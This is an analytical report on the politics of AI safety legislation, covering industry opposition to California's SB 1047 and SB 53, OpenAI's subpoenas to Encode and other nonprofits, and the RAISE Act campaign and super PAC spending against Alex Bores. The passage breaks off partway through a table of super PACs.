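Andreessen Horowitz (2024), also known as a16z, formally set out its objections to the bill in a 14-page letter to Wiener on 2 August. The letter replied to one he had published a month earlier. His open letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), complained about the two firms' letters, podcasts, social media posts and website. Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, argued that the bill was probably unconstitutional because it would burden commerce between states and regulate developers with no connection to California. He thought the $100 million threshold would soon catch startups. He also objected that company officers would have to make judgment calls about uncertain risks under penalty of perjury.

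The letter does not discuss the sponsors' funders, and Ramaswamy called Wiener's aim of protecting Californians "laudable". A legislator could check most of his points. For example, Wiener had said that the shutdown requirement covered only models within the developer's control. Ramaswamy replied that this limit applied only to derivatives of a model and that the original stayed covered wherever it was, a claim anyone could check against the bill's definitions.

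The official letter from Tan's company, which roughly 140 startups signed, also addressed only the bill, at least in the passages that the press quoted. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* quotes its argument that responsibility for misuse should rest "with those who abuse these tools". The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* quotes a warning that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener disputed this. Under the bill, developers could face perjury charges only if they lied to the state about a model's design or testing.

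The policy groups' objections were, if anything, more technical. In June several of them signed R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*. International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), a copy from one signatory, gives the date. The groups objected that developers would have to guarantee in advance that nobody could misuse a model, that compliance would be expensive, and that the liability rules would gradually end open-source AI near the frontier. Their most original objection was that, because computing gets cheaper so quickly, the cost threshold could cover one company's model but not a similar one that a competitor trained six months later.

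In August eight groups, including R Street, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and TechFreedom, signed NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), which asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. They called the harms the bill addressed "entirely theoretical" but accepted that its supporters had made amendments "in good faith". The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) sent its own veto request on 12 September, which covered investment, compliance costs and liability. Neither letter mentions donors.

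The trade groups' public statements followed the same pattern:

- Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, ran a campaign page called *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. It listed Chau's Alliance for the Future among the bill's opponents and quoted Dean Ball at length, but it left out donors. The quotation came from an article in which Ball imagined a hacker who gets ChatGPT to write a convincing email to a wastewater plant, and asked how the developer could have known. The page describes an early version of the bill, so it probably predates Ball's essay about the donors.
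- The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched, favoured a veto because it thought the bill would burden open-source developers and leave startups more dependent on proprietary systems. It didn't mention donors either.
- TechNet's director for California, Dylan Hoffman, told the news site Semafor that developers would struggle to foresee how people might misuse a model, and that companies preferred a single federal standard. His comments there don't touch on funding.

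These documents weren't all independent. NVCA's letter of 6 August to the Assembly Appropriations Committee repeats, almost word for word, the R Street coalition's sentence about "severe unintended consequences". A later open letter to Newsom, *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, repeats most of a sentence from an Andreessen Horowitz letter that Goldman quoted in July. The first drafters left donors out, and the groups that borrowed their wording did the same, so the absence of donors from so many letters reflects fewer separate decisions than it seems to.

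The open letter is the only formal document that the donor argument came close to entering. It had 228 signatures, including a few duplicates, and its text covers only open source, investment and the quality of the evidence. But signers could attach personal messages to the governor, and Ron Williams, chief executive of the AI company Kindo, used his to argue that money from effective altruists "heavily taints the bill". He called the movement a cult and brought up Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud. He also claimed, without offering evidence, that Wiener was working with foreign actors. Dozens of other people left messages, and none mentioned effective altruist funding. An investor at Samsung Next came closest, complaining about "dogmatic thought leaders that make their livings by inspiring fear."

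Chau signed too. He had attacked the donors in From the New World, but in his message to Newsom he asked him only to protect open research and open software.

In 2024 the donor argument appeared mainly in posts, podcasts and opinion pieces, such as Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, and almost never in official letters. The reasons were probably tactical. A letter accusing Wiener of serving a billionaire's agenda was unlikely to persuade him to amend the bill, and Newsom belonged to Wiener's party and had to keep working with him. The investors also had their own money at stake. Ramaswamy cited his firm's funds' investments in nearly 100 AI developers as evidence of expertise. If the same letter had attacked the other side's money, the bill's supporters could have pointed to those investments in reply.

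### The Democrats in Congress

On 7 August, Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and her party's senior member on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Ball later made much the same complaint and attributed the bill's priorities to the funding of the groups that advised Wiener. Lofgren offered no such explanation and wrote that she was confident of Wiener's "good intentions". She objected that the science of testing AI systems for danger was too immature to support the bill.

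After the August amendments, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in the House, wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). They agreed that the bill had improved but still opposed it. They thought the federal government could better guard against AI-designed weapons by controlling the physical tools needed to make them. They worried about undue influence by the large AI companies. If only a few such firms had to comply, they argued, those firms could steer the regulator to protect their own position.

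Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, was blunter. On KQED she called the bill "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed." Her own motives came under suspicion because Politico had reported that Wiener might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. She denied that this had anything to do with her position.

None of these three questioned who paid the bill's backers. They had less reason than the investors to worry about being called self-interested, and more reason to avoid insulting a fellow Democrat. Their letters are good evidence that people could strongly oppose SB 1047 without the donor argument, but reveal little about what the three thought of the donors in private.

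### The same money in news reports

Reporters wrote about the funding without using it against the bill. On 5 June, Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (2024) described the Center for AI Safety as part of the EA movement and said it had received "millions in donations" from Moskovitz. It added that Elon Musk had given millions to the Future of Life Institute, another supporter of the bill. Semafor used these links to explain who the backers were and how they might get on with a second Trump administration. The reporter's own doubt about the bill was that companies would be hard to persuade because the catastrophes were still hypothetical.

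Goldman wrote in Fortune on 15 July that Open Philanthropy funded the Center and had ties to the "controversial" EA movement. That adjective is not quite neutral, but she described Tan's post as a "dismissive swipe" and gave much more space to people's views of the bill's requirements.

Ball started from the same grants. To use them as an argument against the bill, a critic also has to argue that the money affected the advice Wiener got or the bill he wrote, and that readers should therefore trust the bill less. Ball tried to show this. Semafor and Goldman only reported the grants, as reporters ordinarily do when they quote an advocacy group.

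Even plain descriptions of the funding could mislead a little. Semafor named Moskovitz and Goldman named Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz largely funds, so a reader of both articles could easily count one donor as two. Neither article named the funders of the bill's other two sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, so readers learned mostly about the part of the coalition with the clearest EA money.

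### What Newsom's veto message can show

Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out models by size and cost. He warned that this focus could give the public "a false sense of security" and that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large system. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". Some opponents had argued that there was no problem to solve or that California had no role in solving it, and Newsom wrote that he disagreed with both arguments.

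Newsom didn't mention donors in his veto message. This is some evidence that he didn't think the donor argument would strengthen his case, but it doesn't show that the argument had no effect on him. He also didn't mention open-source software or developers' liability, the two objections that opponents had repeated all summer, and it would be rash to conclude that those had no effect either. If the talk of billionaires and cults had made Newsom or his staff more wary of the Center's experts, he would have been very unlikely to say so in a veto message.

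Newsom's wording may show one trace of outside influence. Lofgren had told Wiener that she supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used the same words to describe the work of the federal AI Safety Institute, though both could have taken the phrase from somewhere else. Lofgren also saw her own argument in the veto. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she repeated that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data". But she wanted to leave the subject to Congress, while Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". If any opponent's letter helped to shape his reasons, hers is the most likely one, and in it she argued entirely from the bill and the state of the science.

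## OpenAI's demand to know who funded Encode during the SB 53 debate

In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the California Assembly, OpenAI sent a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents, to Encode, one of the bill's three sponsors, to make it name its donors. Critics of SB 1047 had raised the funding question in posts and podcasts, which their targets could ignore, but Encode had to answer the subpoena or give legal grounds for refusing. OpenAI asked about Elon Musk, who was suing the company, and about other competitors, while the critics of SB 1047 had mostly complained about effective altruist donors.

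### Musk's lawsuit and Encode's brief

Musk and Sam Altman were among OpenAI's founders in 2015, when it was a non-profit. By 2024 it ran its business through a subsidiary that the non-profit controlled, and it wanted to become a more ordinary company. Musk sued in federal court in August 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that he accused OpenAI of breaking its original contract by putting business interests first. Musk had his own business interest, since he runs the rival company xAI. In February 2025 he offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI, and he asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, to help pay for it. Fortune (2026) reported from the court documents that neither Zuckerberg nor Meta joined the bid.

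Encode filed an amicus brief, a submission from an outsider advising the court, on 27 December 2024. The *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) supported only the part of Musk's motion that asked the judge to stop the restructuring. Musk's side agreed to the filing, and the court accepted it without OpenAI's agreement.

Encode argued that the law bound the non-profit's board to its charitable mission, which was to develop AI safely for everyone's benefit. Directors of the planned new company would have to weigh public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI had also promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to start helping it. Encode doubted that a company that owed its investors a return could keep that promise.

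A group worried about AI risk could hold these views without Musk's help. In its press release, Encode (2024) quoted the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who both objected to the restructuring on similar grounds.

Encode also declared in the brief that nobody except itself and its lawyers had paid to prepare or submit it. That rules out Musk having paid for the brief, but the declaration didn't cover who funded Encode's salaries and rent, so OpenAI could still ask who did.

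OpenAI filed counterclaims against Musk on 9 April (OpenAI, 2025). These gave it a legal reason to seek evidence from outsiders about Musk's actions against the company. It subpoenaed Meta in June. According to Quartz, OpenAI then relied on a court order of 9 July that treated Musk's takeover bid as relevant to the first phase of the case.

### What OpenAI asked for

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, had worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund during the SB 1047 campaign. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August, one addressed to Encode and one to Calvin personally. Calvin says that the first went to Encode's corporate address and that a sheriff's deputy brought the second to his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

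Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, published the list of requests in October and invited people to judge it for themselves. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, a post very critical of the company, transcribed all nine:

| Request | What OpenAI wanted | Limited to Musk, named associates or a takeover bid? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents on any part Musk played in founding Encode | Yes |
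| 2 | Documents on any involvement by Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute in Encode's work concerning OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| 3 | Communications with the same people and organisations about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| 4 | Documents on gifts, grants, loans or investments from Musk, made directly or indirectly | Yes |
| 5 | Documents showing all of Encode's funders, with the amount and date of each contribution | No |
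| 6 | All documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure, and any change to it | No |
| 7 | All documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI | No |
| 8 | Documents on any part Musk played in an open letter to OpenAI about its restructuring | Yes |
| 9 | Documents on the February 2025 bid for OpenAI, or any other bid | Yes |

Most of the list concerns Musk, as OpenAI said. The funding request was broad but would have been easy to meet, because it asked only for documents "sufficient to show" who had paid Encode. A list of donors would probably have been enough.

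Request 7 was far more intrusive. It doesn't mention legislators, but Calvin was fair to say that OpenAI wanted his private texts and emails with them, because a message to Senator Scott Wiener's staff about an amendment is a communication about SB 53. The request also covered any message from a former OpenAI employee about the bill's whistleblower protections, and OpenAI would have learned who wrote it.

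OpenAI's lawyers asked for everything on SB 53, "including" anything that involved Musk, so he was only an example of what the request covered. In request 8, they asked only about Musk's connection to the open letter, and they could have limited the SB 53 request in the same way.

Encode was one of at least seven non-profits that received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Another, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, reportedly had to look for documents on SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed almost a year before. Field's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025) reports that OpenAI also asked that group about AB 501, a California bill that might have blocked its restructuring. AB 501 was at least related to the subject of the lawsuit, but it is much harder to see how SB 1047 was.

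### OpenAI's reasons

In September, Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, defended the subpoenas in remarks to the San Francisco Standard. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes her as saying that the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them." OpenAI wanted to know whether the groups' backers held "direct equity stakes in competitors", which in this case were worth billions of dollars.

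It was reasonable for OpenAI to want to know who funded Encode. If a rival were secretly paying non-profits to obstruct OpenAI, a judge or legislator would probably weigh those groups' arguments differently. Musk had already sued the company, tried to buy it and asked another competitor for help, so it was fair to wonder whether he was also working through advocacy groups.

But OpenAI had little evidence that he was. It suspected one group, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, partly because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple behind the company told the Standard that they had named it after the street, which used to be called Tesla Street.

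Kwon gave a fuller defence on 10 October, after Calvin had published his account. He wrote that Encode was one of the first outside groups to support Musk in court and that its funding "has not been fully disclosed". He thought a safety organisation siding with Musk "raises legitimate questions about what is going on", and he wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". Kwon said a subpoena was a routine step and not an accusation of wrongdoing. He also said that deputies often deliver legal papers as a part-time job and that the deputy in this case had phoned ahead.

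He later gave a similar reason for the subpoenas to the other groups. He said their campaigning against the restructuring after Musk sued "raised transparency questions about who was funding them and whether there was any coordination" (Zeff, 2025, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*).

Kwon dismissed the complaints about request 7 as a fuss over the word "all". He said lawyers normally begin with broad language and then negotiate over what the other side will produce. This is common practice and may explain why the request was so broad, but it doesn't explain why the subpoena covered SB 53. Kwon's own first post comes closer to explaining that. He wrote that OpenAI had been asking "for some time" who was funding Encode's work on both the lawsuit and SB 53. So whatever its lawyers meant by "all", the company was deliberately asking who paid for the SB 53 campaign.

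Kwon also denied that OpenAI had opposed the bill, and said it had only offered "comments for harmonization with other standards." OpenAI's letter to Newsom's office makes that hard to accept. In *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, Goldman (2025) writes that OpenAI asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had joined a framework such as the European Union's AI code of practice. Kwon pointed out in the same post that OpenAI had signed the European code and tested its models with the federal government, so the company could have escaped much of the law under its own proposal. Zeff also reports that OpenAI's policy staff lobbied against the bill because they preferred uniform federal rules.

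### How Calvin and Johnston replied

Calvin told the Standard in September about the questions on Musk and said the documents OpenAI wanted didn't exist. He kept quiet about the SB 53 request until Newsom had signed the bill because, he told Goldman, he hadn't wanted the public debate to become a story about a fight between Encode and OpenAI. He was also annoyed by a recent post in which Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company had "worked to improve" SB 53.

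In his thread of 10 October, Calvin wrote that Musk didn't fund Encode, had never spoken to its staff and wasn't behind SB 53. He accepted that if OpenAI had only asked Encode about its funders and its contacts with Musk, "maybe you could argue it was in good faith." He objected that OpenAI had demanded his private communications about a bill that would regulate the company, while legislators were still debating that bill. He believed OpenAI had used the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

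Encode had three full-time employees. Calvin told Field that lawyers working for free had saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, but he still called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life.

Tyler Johnston is the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, a watchdog that had helped publish a long critical report on OpenAI and had organised the open letter about its restructuring. He and the group each received a subpoena from OpenAI in August. The group had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. Johnston wrote that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would gladly have answered "man I wish". But OpenAI wanted the names of all the group's funders and everything it had on OpenAI's governance. Johnston said this would have amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had talked to about the restructuring.

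Johnston didn't have to hand most of that over, but when he tried to buy legal insurance after the subpoena, every insurer refused. At least one told him that it was worried about the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable", he told Field. A watchdog that can't get insurance has to be more careful about what it publishes. This is Johnston's own account, and it doesn't prove that OpenAI intended to make his group uninsurable.

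The Midas Project's case is also harder for Kwon to defend than Encode's, because Encode had chosen to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit and the Midas Project hadn't. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, wrote in posts that thezvi reproduced that he knew of two other subpoenaed groups that hadn't filed one either. All of these groups had campaigned against the restructuring. Page, who disclosed that he had worked with several of them, accepted that the counterclaims entitled OpenAI to evidence about Musk's alleged harassment, but he thought the requests went far beyond that. He also thought companies very rarely subpoena a non-profit for filing an amicus brief.

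James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, largely agreed. He told Field it was "really hard" to see how the groups' funding was relevant, given how speculative the links to Musk were. He suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay their legal fees. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn’t seem great." He agreed that Musk was out to get the company, but thought it should avoid becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one."

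None of them could know what OpenAI's executives had intended. The journalist Timothy Lee offered a less sinister explanation, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and hadn't supervised them closely. That may be why the subpoenas were so broad. But Kwon had the chance to say so and defended the requests instead.

### What the court decided

At the end of August, a federal magistrate judge blocked OpenAI, at least for now, from gathering more evidence about Musk's takeover bid and Meta's part in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). NDTV reported that Musk's lawyers had complained of "expansive discovery" and that OpenAI's lawyers rejected that description. The judge seems to have sided with Musk on this. Field quotes the court as reconsidering its earlier permission after seeing how much OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening".

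Calvin correctly cited the order as a rebuke to OpenAI, but it concerned the takeover bid and was not a ruling on Encode's subpoena. It undercut request 9 and the questions about Meta, but did not settle whether Encode had to name its donors or hand over its messages about SB 53.

Encode refused to produce any documents, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied to its objection. Kwon's account is consistent with this. He wrote that Calvin's lawyer had denied having some of the material and had refused to respond on the rest, adding, "Discovery is now closed, and that’s that." He complained that most of OpenAI's questions were still unanswered. So the negotiation he had described as normal practice did little to narrow request 7.

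OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The trial in Musk's case opened on 28 April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Lectures Musk, Altman on Trading Social Media Barbs*, 2026). OpenAI won in May because Musk had sued too late (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Magistrate Judge Wang agrees with Plaintiffs’ motion to get depositions*, 2026). That outcome doesn't show whether Musk had been working through non-profits.

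### What Encode had disclosed

Encode does publish some information about its money. Encode's *Donate* page names seven institutional funders:

- America's Promise Alliance
- Archewell Foundation
- Future of Life Institute
- Heising-Simons Foundation
- Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund
- Survival and Flourishing Fund
- We Are Family Foundation

The page also says that Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at frontier AI companies, though it has accepted donations from those companies' ordinary employees. It gives no amounts or dates, and it says Encode's supporters "include" the seven funders, so there may be others. The page is undated, so it is poor evidence of what OpenAI could have looked up in August 2025. Kwon was right that Encode hadn't fully disclosed its funding, though it had no general legal duty to do so.

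Two names on the list are relevant to OpenAI's suspicions. One is the Future of Life Institute, which OpenAI named in requests 2 and 3 and which had received millions from Musk, as Semafor reported in 2024. This is the closest thing to a link between Musk and Encode, but it is weak because a gift to the institute doesn't give Musk a say in which groups it supports, let alone in what those groups do.

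The Survival and Flourishing Fund fits O'Leary's question much better. Its main funder, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's closest competitors. He was therefore a far better candidate than Musk if OpenAI wanted to find an Encode backer with a financial interest in a competitor. Encode's policy bars donations from executives of AI companies but, as worded, not from their investors.

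OpenAI's concern about competitors and the older complaint about EA donors therefore both apply to Tallinn, but they are different charges. Critics of SB 1047 mostly said that Tallinn's beliefs about AI had too much influence on legislators. O'Leary asked whether a backer stood to make money from OpenAI's troubles. The nine requests mention neither Tallinn nor Anthropic, though an answer to request 5 would have revealed any grants from his fund.

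### The arguments against SB 53

Investors and trade groups seem to have made little or no use of the EA charge against SB 53. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*, published on 5 September 2025, reported that their complaints had shifted since the year before, from liability rules to needless paperwork, forced disclosure of trade secrets, and a patchwork of state laws.

Transformer heard that they made these arguments mostly in Wiener's office and much less in public, so someone may have brought up EA money in a private meeting. But critics of SB 1047 had used the donor argument mainly in public, and in 2025 the opponents put little effort into a public campaign.

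SB 53 was also harder to attack over its supporters' funding. Wiener had based it on the report of Newsom's own experts, one of whom, Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047. Critics could still point out that Encode was a sponsor, but they would have had difficulty presenting the whole idea as one that EA donors had persuaded a senator to adopt. SB 53 also asked less of companies than SB 1047 had, since it did not make them liable for catastrophes that their models caused.

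Dean Ball, who had written the most detailed version of the donor argument against SB 1047, was less critical of its successor, SB 53. He had recently left a job as a White House AI adviser, and he told Transformer he was about 75 percent confident the bill would become law by the end of September. Ball doubted that compulsory disclosures would make the average American trust AI companies more, but added, "That doesn’t mean the bill isn’t worth doing."

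After Newsom signed the bill, Trump administration officials publicly attacked its supporters. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, of using regulation against smaller companies. Sriram Krishnan, who had hosted Martin Casado's attack on SB 1047's funders and now also worked at the White House, called AI safety advocates out of touch. In the remarks Zeff quotes, Krishnan told them to talk to "people in the real world" who used and sold AI, and didn't mention their donors.

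Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media and a supporter of SB 53, told the Sacramento Bee that Newsom might give in to the bill's opponents because he "needs money from the tech industry." Transformer repeated the remark and noted that the technology investor Ron Conway was reportedly helping to pay for Newsom's redistricting campaign. Newsom signed the bill 24 days later.

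## The RAISE Act and the campaign against Alex Bores

After Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, the industry turned to New York, where the RAISE Act was waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. Opponents had campaigned against the bill since the spring but had almost never attacked its supporters' donors. They made funding an issue only after Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the bill's two sponsors, ran for Congress, and by then they were mostly attacking Bores rather than the bill.

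### What opponents said and spent in 2025

Eight industry and policy groups, including NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and TechFreedom, wrote to the legislature's leaders on 12 May. In R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), they argued that audits and pre-release testing would burden small developers most, and that a developer could be held responsible for products other people had built on its model. They also asked why the bill exempted Empire AI, the state's computing project for universities, arguing that the state shouldn't exempt any AI models if they were inherently dangerous.

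The AI Alliance (2025) followed on 10 June with a letter about open-source models. It argued that an open model's original developer can't prevent misuse, because the people who deploy the model control how it is used. It also said the bill would be a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York, and called the amount of computation used in training a bad measure of risk because smaller models were already competing with the largest ones.

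A week later, NetChoice asked Hochul to veto the bill. In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025) made one argument that had played little part in California. The bill required companies to describe how they would reduce the risk of critical harm, and Hedger thought this would violate the First Amendment by forcing them to express opinions about their own products. He relied on a federal appeals court's ruling in NetChoice's earlier case against California. He also credited the bill's sponsors with "noble intentions".

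The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and venture capital firms including Andreessen Horowitz, was the most visible spender against the bill. It planned to spend six figures on advertising, lobbying and fieldwork, according to Route Fifty's *'Little tech' lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills*. The network warned on its campaign page, *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, that every startup would eventually cross the $100 million threshold because the bill added up training costs over a company's whole life.

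By October the network had spent or committed at least $300,000, as Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported from state disclosures and advertising records:

- The network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 for the year. One firm, J Strategies, offered "grassroots mobilization" through social media, online petitions and community outreach.
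- It had spent almost $60,000 on Google advertisements against the RAISE Act, which Google had shown more than six million times since late June.
- It had spent between $57,000 and almost $70,000 on Facebook advertisements, which ran about two million times. Some gave readers a form letter to send to Hochul.

The total includes some spending on other New York bills and leaves out the network's advertisements on X, which doesn't publish what advertisers pay.

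The AI Alliance began running its own advertisements on 23 November, with the title "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth" (The Verge, *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*). The American Innovators Network softened its tone after Hochul signed a rewritten bill in December. Its director, Vanessa Day, wrote that the network shared the law's intent but still worried about a patchwork of state rules (American Innovators Network, *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*).

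None of these groups mentioned the donors behind the bill's supporters in the three letters or on the network's campaign page. Donors also don't come up in the passages Transformer quotes from Chamber of Progress's letter to Hochul or those Route Fifty quotes from the network's memo. Lobbyists may have raised the subject in private, but they kept it out of what they sent to officials, as in the SB 1047 fight.

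The bill's own sponsors were the ones who talked about money. State Senator Andrew Gounardes told City & State (2025, republished by Route Fifty) that the biggest spenders in tech were the people who had "bankrolled Donald Trump's campaign." Bores said nobody should take advice on technology from Andreessen Horowitz, because it had hired Daniel Penny, whom a jury had acquitted in the subway death of Jordan Neely. That remark has even less to do with the text of a bill than Garry Tan's post about effective altruists. A statement on the New York State Senate's website accused "Big Tech and venture capitalists" of paying for a disinformation campaign. Bores later told Transformer that groups that had lost the argument wanted to "carpet bomb the legislative process with money".

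The RAISE Act had no official outside sponsors, so its opponents couldn't trace one group's grants to the bill, as Dean Ball had done with the Center for AI Safety in California. Bores also has a master's degree in machine learning and spent several years in the industry. He can read the research himself, so Ball's point about legislators who rely on donor-funded experts applies less well to him.

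### From "ideological" to "bought and sold"

Bores announced on 20 October 2025 that he was running for New York's 12th congressional district, a safely Democratic seat in Manhattan that Jerry Nadler was giving up. Four weeks later, the super PAC Leading the Future named him as its first target. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors had launched Leading the Future that August with more than $100 million.

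TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores* quotes a statement in which the group's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, accused Bores of advancing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would hold back the whole country on AI jobs. Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025) dates the statement to 17 November. "Ideological" may have referred to effective altruism, but the accusation was about Bores's beliefs rather than his funders.

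Leading the Future's early advertisements weren't about donors either. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, quotes one that warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". *AI tried to bury this politician* (Nguyen, 2026), an article in The Verge, describes another that attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with contracts from the federal immigration agency. Bores replied that he had quit over the immigration work, and sent the group a cease-and-desist letter. He also pointed out that Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was helping to pay for the attacks.

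On 12 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards. A week later the group's Democratic arm, the Jobs and Democracy PAC, spent its first $450,000 supporting Bores. A large AI company was now openly funding part of the campaign on his side, so Leading the Future could name one of the funders behind it.

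By May, Vlasto was telling Nguyen that Bores was "bought and sold by Anthropic, its investors like Chris Larsen," and by "the Effective Altruist community" and a network of fringe groups. Larsen, a billionaire, co-founded the cryptocurrency company Ripple. Vlasto said his group had been making this point "from day one". The group may have predicted early on that Anthropic would pay for Bores's campaign, but the best-known words of its November statement are about ideology and jobs.

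The people critics accused had changed almost completely in two years. In 2024, Brian Chau and Martin Casado named Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. In 2025, OpenAI asked mainly about Elon Musk. In his statement to Nguyen, Vlasto listed effective altruists third and named neither Moskovitz nor Tallinn, although both had invested in Anthropic.

Part of the reason is probably that the money had changed. Anthropic had announced its gift on its own website, and Larsen had set up a super PAC for this race. The audience had changed too. Casado was talking to people who follow technology, while Leading the Future had to persuade Manhattan Democrats. Few of them had an opinion about effective altruism, but they could easily understand the claim that a big AI company was buying a candidate. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the EA Forum, reproduces a passage in which the Bores campaign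 made fun of Leading the Future's early attempts, describing glossy mailers sent to people who had "never heard the word 'doomer'" and wouldn't like it if they had.

Most critics in 2024 thought that the donors sincerely believed something false, but Vlasto made a claim about profit. He said that Anthropic and its allies wanted to "buy regulatory control of AI for themselves". To support this, he would have to show that the RAISE Act, or whatever Bores would do in Congress, favours Anthropic over its competitors. The act puts the same duties on Anthropic as on OpenAI. Anthropic could still gain if it already does most of what the law requires and a rival doesn't, but Vlasto offered no evidence of this. Leading the Future had itself gone along with the version that Hochul signed, according to *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi,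 2026).

Some critics combined the old targets with the new one. *The $43 Billion Machine*, by the advocacy group Bull Moose Project, presents EA's largest donors and Anthropic's founders, investors and employees as a single political operation. These people have already given only $5.9 billion of the $43 billion and have publicly promised the other $37.8 billion, so the headline figure is a poor measure of what anyone spent on a bill or a candidate.

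### The evidence for the charge

Vlasto was right that effective altruists organised for Bores. On the day that Bores announced his campaign, Neyman (2025), in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, asked readers of the forum LessWrong to give him up to $7,000 each, the legal maximum for a primary and a general election together. Neyman, who wrote in a personal capacity, reasoned as follows:

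1. Bores had about a 20 percent chance of winning.
2. Each additional $85,000 on launch day would raise that chance by one percentage point. Gifts on that day were worth more than later ones, because campaigns publicise their first-day totals to attract endorsements.
3. Electing Bores would reduce existential risk by about 1 in 5,000, through his votes, his influence on spending bills and the example that he would set for other politicians.

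The third number is a guess about the far future that nobody can check, and Neyman said it depended on his own views about AI. But the post shows that these donors cared about a single House seat because they wanted someone in Congress who would put catastrophic risk from AI first.

The post also suggests some contact with the campaign. Neyman had a long appeal ready on launch day, with a special donation link. A commenter explained that the link let the campaign see where the money came from. Another commenter suggested that donors might coordinate so the campaign would notice how many of them cared about AI safety. A third praised Bores's "great EA-minded staff".

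All of this is ordinary behaviour for an interest group. US law limits how much each person can give and makes the donations public. The donors were also unsure how Bores would act if elected. One commenter found it "troubling" that he had talked about winning the AI race, and wondered whether he would ever support a pause in AI development.

The order of events is a bigger problem for the word "bought". The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, four months before Neyman's appeal and eight months before Anthropic's gift, so the money rewarded Bores for a bill he had already written. It could still have made him more attentive to Anthropic in Congress, and it could encourage other legislators to write such bills in the hope of similar help. Adam Kovacevich, who founded Chamber of Progress, thinks such spending is partly meant to influence other politicians. In his view, Public First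 Action wanted them to know it would back them if they led on AI regulation, while Leading the Future wanted them to know it would oppose them if they did so without the industry.

The outside spending is the stronger part of Vlasto's case. The Verge (2026) describes three super PACs that supported Bores, and each had some connection to Anthropic:

| Super PAC | Known source of money | Connection to Anthropic |
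|---|---|---|
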